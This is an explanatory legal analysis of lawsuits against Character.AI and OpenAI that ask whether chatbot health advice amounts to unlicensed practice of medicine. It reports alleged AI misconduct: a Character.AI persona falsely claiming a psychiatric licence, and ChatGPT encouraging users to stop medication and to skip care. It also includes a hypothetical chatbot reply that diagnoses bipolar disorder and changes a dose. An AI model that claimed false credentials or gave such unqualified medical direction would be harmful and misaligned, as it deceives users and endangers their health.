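Pennsylvania has made the most direct attempt to apply an ordinary medical licensing law to a chatbot company. On 1 May 2026 it sued Character Technologies, which owns Character.AI. In the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the state's medical board asks a court "to restrain the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery".

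The suit concerns Emilie, a character that a user created on the platform. According to the law firm Dechert, Emilie allegedly offered to perform psychiatric assessments and claimed to have practised psychiatry for seven years. When asked, the character also allegedly claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false number. Users had interacted with it more than 45,000 times by mid-April. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* describes the suit as the first of its kind announced by a governor.

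Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* points out that Pennsylvania's case relies on a decades-old licensing act and cites no AI statute. The law firm thinks such acts "likely apply" to AI tools as they do to people. If a court agrees, Rosenthal's lawyers could cite its decision, though it would not bind a California judge. Pennsylvania also has easier facts than Rosenthal, because a chatbot that invents a licence number is holding itself out as a doctor. The state could win on that ground without the court deciding whether medical advice from a chatbot that is openly a machine counts as practising medicine. No ruling has emerged so far.

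The cases against OpenAI have not produced such a ruling either. In a 2026 federal decision reported by Courthouse News, Judge Richard Seeborg considered only whether to halt a suit because a similar case was pending in state court. The suit includes an Unfair Competition Law claim, but he did not rule on the merits of that claim.

### What a disclaimer changes

A chatbot's statement that it is not a doctor is a good defence to a charge that it held itself out as one. The statement also makes a violation of AB 489 unlikely, because that act concerns false impressions, but the chatbot could still violate it by later calling itself a psychiatrist.

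The disclaimer offers much less protection under the other part of section 2052, which makes it an offence to diagnose a patient without a licence, whatever the patient believes about the person doing it. Otherwise an unlicensed person could legally open a surgery by telling patients he had no medical training.

California lets some unlicensed practitioners work if they make certain written disclosures. Under sections 2053.5 and 2053.6, reproduced by LegalFina, they must give the client a plain-language statement that says they are not licensed physicians and describes the treatment, the theory behind it and their own training. The client must acknowledge the statement in writing, and the practitioner must keep the acknowledgement for three years. Unlicensed naturopaths use this exemption, and the California Board of Naturopathic Medicine's *FAQs* tell them to inform each client in writing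 before treatment begins.

A sentence at the end of a ChatGPT reply falls far short of this. The exemption is also meant for treatment that is "alternative or complementary" to licensed medicine, which rules out advice on lithium. A practitioner loses the exemption by prescribing prescription drugs or by breaking the condition that Winters's lawyers quote about stopping them. Against Rosenthal, OpenAI could argue that supporting a decision to stop a drug does not amount to recommending it.

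A disclaimer is one piece of evidence among others in a negligence claim. A clear warning could shift some of the blame to a user who ignored it. But section 2053.6 preserves a client's right to sue for negligence even when the practitioner has made every required disclosure, which suggests that clients do not give up their claims under California law by being informed. A jury might also give little weight to a warning if the rest of the reply told the user exactly what to take.

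### A diagnosis and a change of dose

Suppose a man in Sacramento tells a chatbot that he takes the antidepressant sertraline, and that for a week he has slept three hours a night, talked very fast and spent money he doesn't have. The chatbot replies, "I'm not a doctor, but this looks like bipolar disorder. Antidepressants can set off mania, so I'd halve the sertraline tonight."

The reply very probably contains a diagnosis. The chatbot inferred a disorder from his symptoms and told him what it was. The phrase "looks like" doesn't change much, because doctors also make provisional diagnoses.

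Whether the chatbot prescribed a drug is less certain. It can't send an order to a pharmacy, so it didn't prescribe in the narrow sense, but telling a patient how much of a drug to take is a large part of prescribing. A court could also call that advice treatment. The company has no licence, and the opening disclaimer doesn't undo the diagnosis. The main doubt is whether the company counts as the person who made the diagnosis, since it runs the chatbot but never saw the conversation.

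The advice might be right, since psychiatrists often reduce or stop an antidepressant when a patient becomes manic. That would not be a defence under section 2052, but it would greatly affect the damages the man could recover.

| Law | Application to the reply | What the man could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2052 | Probably broken by the diagnosis, if running the chatbot counts as practising | Nothing directly; the state enforces it |
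| AB 489 | Probably not broken, because the chatbot denied being a doctor | Nothing directly; licensing boards enforce it |
| Negligence per se | Requires a breach of section 2052 that caused his injury | Damages |
| Unfair Competition Law | Requires a breach of section 2052 and lost money or property | A refund of any fees; an order to stop |

If he halved the dose and still ended up in hospital, the company could argue that the mania would have put him there even without the chatbot's advice. AB 316 would not prevent that argument. His best answer would be that any doctor who suspected mania would have arranged for someone to see him that day, whereas the chatbot left him at home with a new dose.

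The chatbot could have given him the same drug information at much lower legal risk by explaining that little sleep and racing speech can be signs of mania and that antidepressants sometimes trigger it, and by advising him to ring his prescriber now and not change the dose on his own. Under a very strict reading of section 2038, that might still count as an attempt to establish whether he had a disorder, but a court would have little reason to adopt a reading that made the safer reply illegal.

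## OpenAI's response in public and in court

OpenAI's defense against Rosenthal's suit is not yet known. By early December 2026, no public statement by OpenAI about the suit had been found, nor any answer, motion or hearing, though some of these may exist. A defendant in a California state court normally has 30 days to respond after being served with the complaint, so if Rosenthal sued there, OpenAI's response may have been due in November.

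OpenAI's statements about similar suits are the best guide to its position on Rosenthal's. CBS News says Rosenthal's claim concerns advice on "treatment", and OpenAI has told other plaintiffs that ChatGPT is not for treatment.

### Statements on the other suits

After seven lawsuits were filed against it in November 2025, several of them over suicides, OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026, it responded more specifically about Sam Nelson, the student who died of an overdose, telling the New York Times that his conversations "took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available". OpenAI added that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical or mental health care, and that the company had kept improving responses in "sensitive and acute situations" with help from mental health experts.

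Two months later, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to Scott Winters's suit over his missed blood clots. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* (2026) quotes Pusateri's statement that "ChatGPT is not a doctor" and that people should never use it as a substitute for care, diagnosis or treatment. He also told CBS News that OpenAI did not design ChatGPT to stand in for a healthcare provider. OpenAI again argued that the model was an old one when it responded to the case of Bowen Wan, who died after stopping her epilepsy drug.

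OpenAI argues that it never meant ChatGPT for medical care, that it told users so, that it has replaced the model, and that its safeguards have improved. A plaintiff could accept some of these arguments and still win the case.

### Whether OpenAI meant ChatGPT for medical use

Pusateri's statement matches the disclaimer in OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT Health. But the company has also encouraged people to ask ChatGPT about their health. It promoted GPT-5 for that purpose in 2025, as Tom's Guide noted, and suggested using ChatGPT Health to understand test results. In June 2026 it published the comparison that favoured its model's answers over physicians'.

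OpenAI can reconcile all this by distinguishing between helping people understand their care and providing it. The distinction works well for explaining a blood test result, but much less well for helping with treatment options, a use OpenAI suggested in July 2026.

Tiffany Brown, a lawyer at Tech Justice Law, argues that OpenAI markets ChatGPT extensively, including "as a resource for people seeking medical information" (Social Media Victims Law Center, *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*). Her claim should be easy to prove, but it doesn't contradict Pusateri, because OpenAI openly offers medical information and denies only that it offers medical care.

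The insurer Nippon Life makes a more damaging version of the argument in its suit over legal advice. According to the National Law Review, the company alleges that OpenAI's publicity about ChatGPT's bar exam results helped convince a woman that ChatGPT could act as her lawyer. On this view, boasting about ChatGPT's results on a professional exam invites people to rely on it as they would on a professional. Comparing ChatGPT with doctors could likewise encourage people to rely on it as a doctor.

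Rosenthal could use only some of this material, because ChatGPT Health and the June 2026 comparison came too late to influence him. The GPT-5 launch or the HealthBench results of May 2025 might have influenced him, but no report indicates that he saw either, and he says he came to ChatGPT to write poems.

OpenAI's intentions may also matter less in court than in a press statement, because California product liability law generally requires a manufacturer to allow for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not foresee medical questions, since it had released HealthBench before Rosenthal wrote his first message.

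### The warning to users

OpenAI has cited its terms of service against Winters. It could also point to the warning under ChatGPT's text box that the chatbot can make mistakes. Users who missed the terms of service would still struggle to say they never saw that warning.

Winters's lawyers reply that the warnings in the conversation were the ones that mattered. The law firm ArentFox Schiff writes in *AI in Health Care* that these allegedly "faded" with prolonged use, and sees implications for informed consent, the principle that patients should understand the risks before they agree to treatment. A patient learns very little about the risk of stopping a particular drug from a general warning about mistakes. If a chatbot recommends a doctor in October and stops doing so by February, the patient could reasonably conclude that he no longer needs one.

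OpenAI's promotion supports both sides on this point. The ChatGPT Health announcement put the disclaimer next to the suggested uses, so a reader would have seen both. But someone who heard only that GPT-5 was good with health questions would have been encouraged to use it without being cautioned.

### Replaced models and better safeguards

OpenAI is right that GPT-4o is gone from ChatGPT, but that does not defeat a claim for damages, because a plaintiff hurt in 2025 is suing over the product he used. The removal helps OpenAI most against Winters's request for a court order that it destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it, because a judge has less reason to forbid something a company has already stopped doing.

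The argument that the model was outdated could be awkward for OpenAI in Rosenthal's case. If he was using GPT-5 when he asked about his mood stabiliser, OpenAI would be arguing that a model it had promoted for health only months earlier was outdated. If he was using GPT-4o after August 2025, he was using a model that OpenAI had brought back for paying customers.

The claim about safeguards has some support. OpenAI's October 2025 update probably improved responses to mania and psychosis, and the company has reported better health answers since. However, its statement on Nelson refers to "acute" situations, which leaves out stable patients who calmly ask whether they still need their tablets.

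Safety improvements can also be used as evidence against the company that made them. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make fixes. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict product liability claims, which require proof of a defect but not of carelessness. A plaintiff with such a claim could show the jury the October 2025 training on mania and argue that OpenAI could have done it sooner.

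### The coordinated proceeding

Many of the state-court suits over ChatGPT are now in Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 (JCCP 5431). California uses this procedure when suits in different counties involve the same questions. One judge handles them all, but unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate case with its own facts and damages.

In November 2025, seven of the plaintiff groups petitioned to have their suits coordinated with an eighth, brought by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide. The lawyers argued that all eight suits concerned the same defendants and the same version of ChatGPT, that OpenAI would probably raise the same defences in each, and that different judges might rule inconsistently on questions appeal courts had barely considered. Their filing appears with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026).

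OpenAI supported the petition. Adam's father, Matthew Raine, opposed it. So did First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after consulting ChatGPT. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on 3 February 2026 and added four suits filed after it, bringing the total to 12. He recommended San Francisco's superior court as the site. He also put every case on hold until a trial judge took over, and barred the parties from arguing before then over whether the complaints were legally sufficient. The Raines had sued months before the other plaintiffs, so they had the most to lose from a delay.

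The plaintiffs proposed the title "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation", but the order uses "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* likewise describes the shared issues as allegations that GPT-4o is a defective product. None of the reasons for bringing the suits together concerned the practice of medicine.

The proceeding had grown to 19 suits by the time Lanier Law Firm published an undated notice, *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. The court had named Rachel Lanier to help lead the plaintiffs' side. Courts normally make such appointments once a trial judge is in charge, so the original hold has probably ended. The judge's name, the timetable and any ruling on the complaints have not been found.

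### Whether Rosenthal has joined

There is no sign of Rosenthal's suit in the proceeding, but the evidence is limited. Bernard and Hendrix list 13 complaints filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026, including four new San Francisco suits that Tech Justice Law expects to join. Rosenthal's is not on the list, which suggests only that he sued on another day or that Bernard and Hendrix missed his case.

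If he sued in state court, either side could ask the coordination judge to add his case. The judge could not add a federal suit, because the procedure covers only California state courts. OpenAI also could not count on a federal judge to wait for the state cases. In 2026, a federal judge refused to halt a suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams's son, even though the bank's suit over the same killing was in the coordinated proceeding, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

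Joining would let Rosenthal share the cost of obtaining and searching OpenAI's internal records, which the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to run to terabytes. But he would lose some control over timing and strategy to the lead lawyers. He would also have less in common with the other plaintiffs if he turned out to have used GPT-5.

Rosenthal's licensing claim would not be the only one there, since ArentFox Schiff places Winters's suit in the same proceeding. The coordination judge could therefore be the first in California to decide whether a chatbot's advice can amount to practising medicine. That decision would probably settle the point for Rosenthal if he had joined and the facts were similar. If he had not joined, his own judge could follow or ignore it. Only a published appeal court decision would bind trial judges across the state, and none on this question has emerged.

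### Misuse and the terms of use

In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI attributed Adam's death to his misuse of ChatGPT. It argued that he had broken its terms, which required a parent's consent for users under 18 and prohibited using the product for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to work.

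That reply should be stronger for an adult asking about his own prescription. Rosenthal had no age limit to break, and nothing in the reports suggests that he tricked ChatGPT into answering. OpenAI would have to argue that asking the question was misuse, even though it trains the model to answer medical questions helpfully. Rosenthal could also use Nippon Life's argument that a restriction in the terms proves OpenAI knew of the danger.

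OpenAI has relied on its warnings in court before. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued it for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely connected him with a lawsuit. As Ballard Spahr (2024) explains, OpenAI argued that it warns users in its terms that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable" and urges care in "high-stakes contexts". It also argued that the user who received the false statement knew it was false. The judge let the case proceed, but OpenAI won it without a trial on 19 May 2025, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

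Walters's defeat is a weak precedent for a medical case. A false statement does little damage to a man's reputation if its only reader doesn't believe it. Rosenthal alleges that he believed ChatGPT, or at least that he acted with its encouragement.

### Causation and earlier illness

OpenAI asked a Florida court to throw out a lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff, Vandana Joshi, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, and says it should have stopped taking part in the discussions and alerted a human who could assess the danger.

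OpenAI would find this argument harder to make against Rosenthal. The gunman made a separate decision to attack other people, whereas Rosenthal says he followed the course he had discussed with ChatGPT and was himself the one harmed. If he told ChatGPT that he meant to stop taking a mood stabiliser, the risk of relapse was obvious.

OpenAI could also argue that Rosenthal, who had a history of depression, might have ended up in hospital anyway. It made a similar point in its answer to the Raines' suit, writing that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. The argument would be harder to make against Allan Brooks, a Canadian whose suit is in the coordinated proceeding and who says he had no earlier mental illness, Fortune reported.

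The plaintiffs who asked for coordination made vulnerability part of their case, arguing that a chatbot designed to seem human and to agree with its users foreseeably makes existing illness worse. California law helps them somewhat, because a defendant who aggravates an existing condition is liable for the aggravation, though not for the condition itself. Rosenthal would still need a psychiatrist to estimate how he would have fared on the mood stabiliser. His records from before June 2025 could be the most important evidence for either side. A long stable period on the drug would support his account, and repeated relapses while taking it would support OpenAI's.

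### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects internet companies from liability for content that other people provide. A social network can usually rely on it when a user posts dangerous medical advice. Joshi's lawyers expected OpenAI to claim this immunity and argued against it in their complaint, according to Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026).

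Section 230 looks like a poor defence to Rosenthal's claims because nobody else wrote ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI could say that the model learned from other people's writing and was responding to the user's own words, and it would have a fair point where ChatGPT merely quotes a web page. But here OpenAI's system produced a new sentence supporting one man's decision to stop his medication.

### Free speech and the meaning of "product"

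Free speech is a more serious defence. The fullest ruling on it so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over a teenager's death, in which the judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment argument. Character.AI had compared the suit to earlier ones, since dismissed, that blamed deaths on music, films and video games. It had also argued that product liability law doesn't apply to services or ideas.

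In 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the product claims in *Garcia* proceed only where they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Rinkerman describes two earlier decisions that Conway discussed. One court refused to treat the video game *Mortal Kombat* as a product when a mother blamed its content for her son's stabbing, while another treated the Lyft app as a product because an injured man blamed its design. The parties in *Garcia* announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning, and it does not bind any judge in California.

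If a California judge adopted the distinction, it would separate Rosenthal's claims into two groups. His lawyers' claim that OpenAI built ChatGPT for engagement concerns the app's design, as does any claim that training made it too agreeable. His claim of unlicensed medical advice concerns what ChatGPT wrote to him. OpenAI could argue that those words are expression, which product law doesn't cover. Rosenthal could accept that and still argue that California's medical licensing law covers them.
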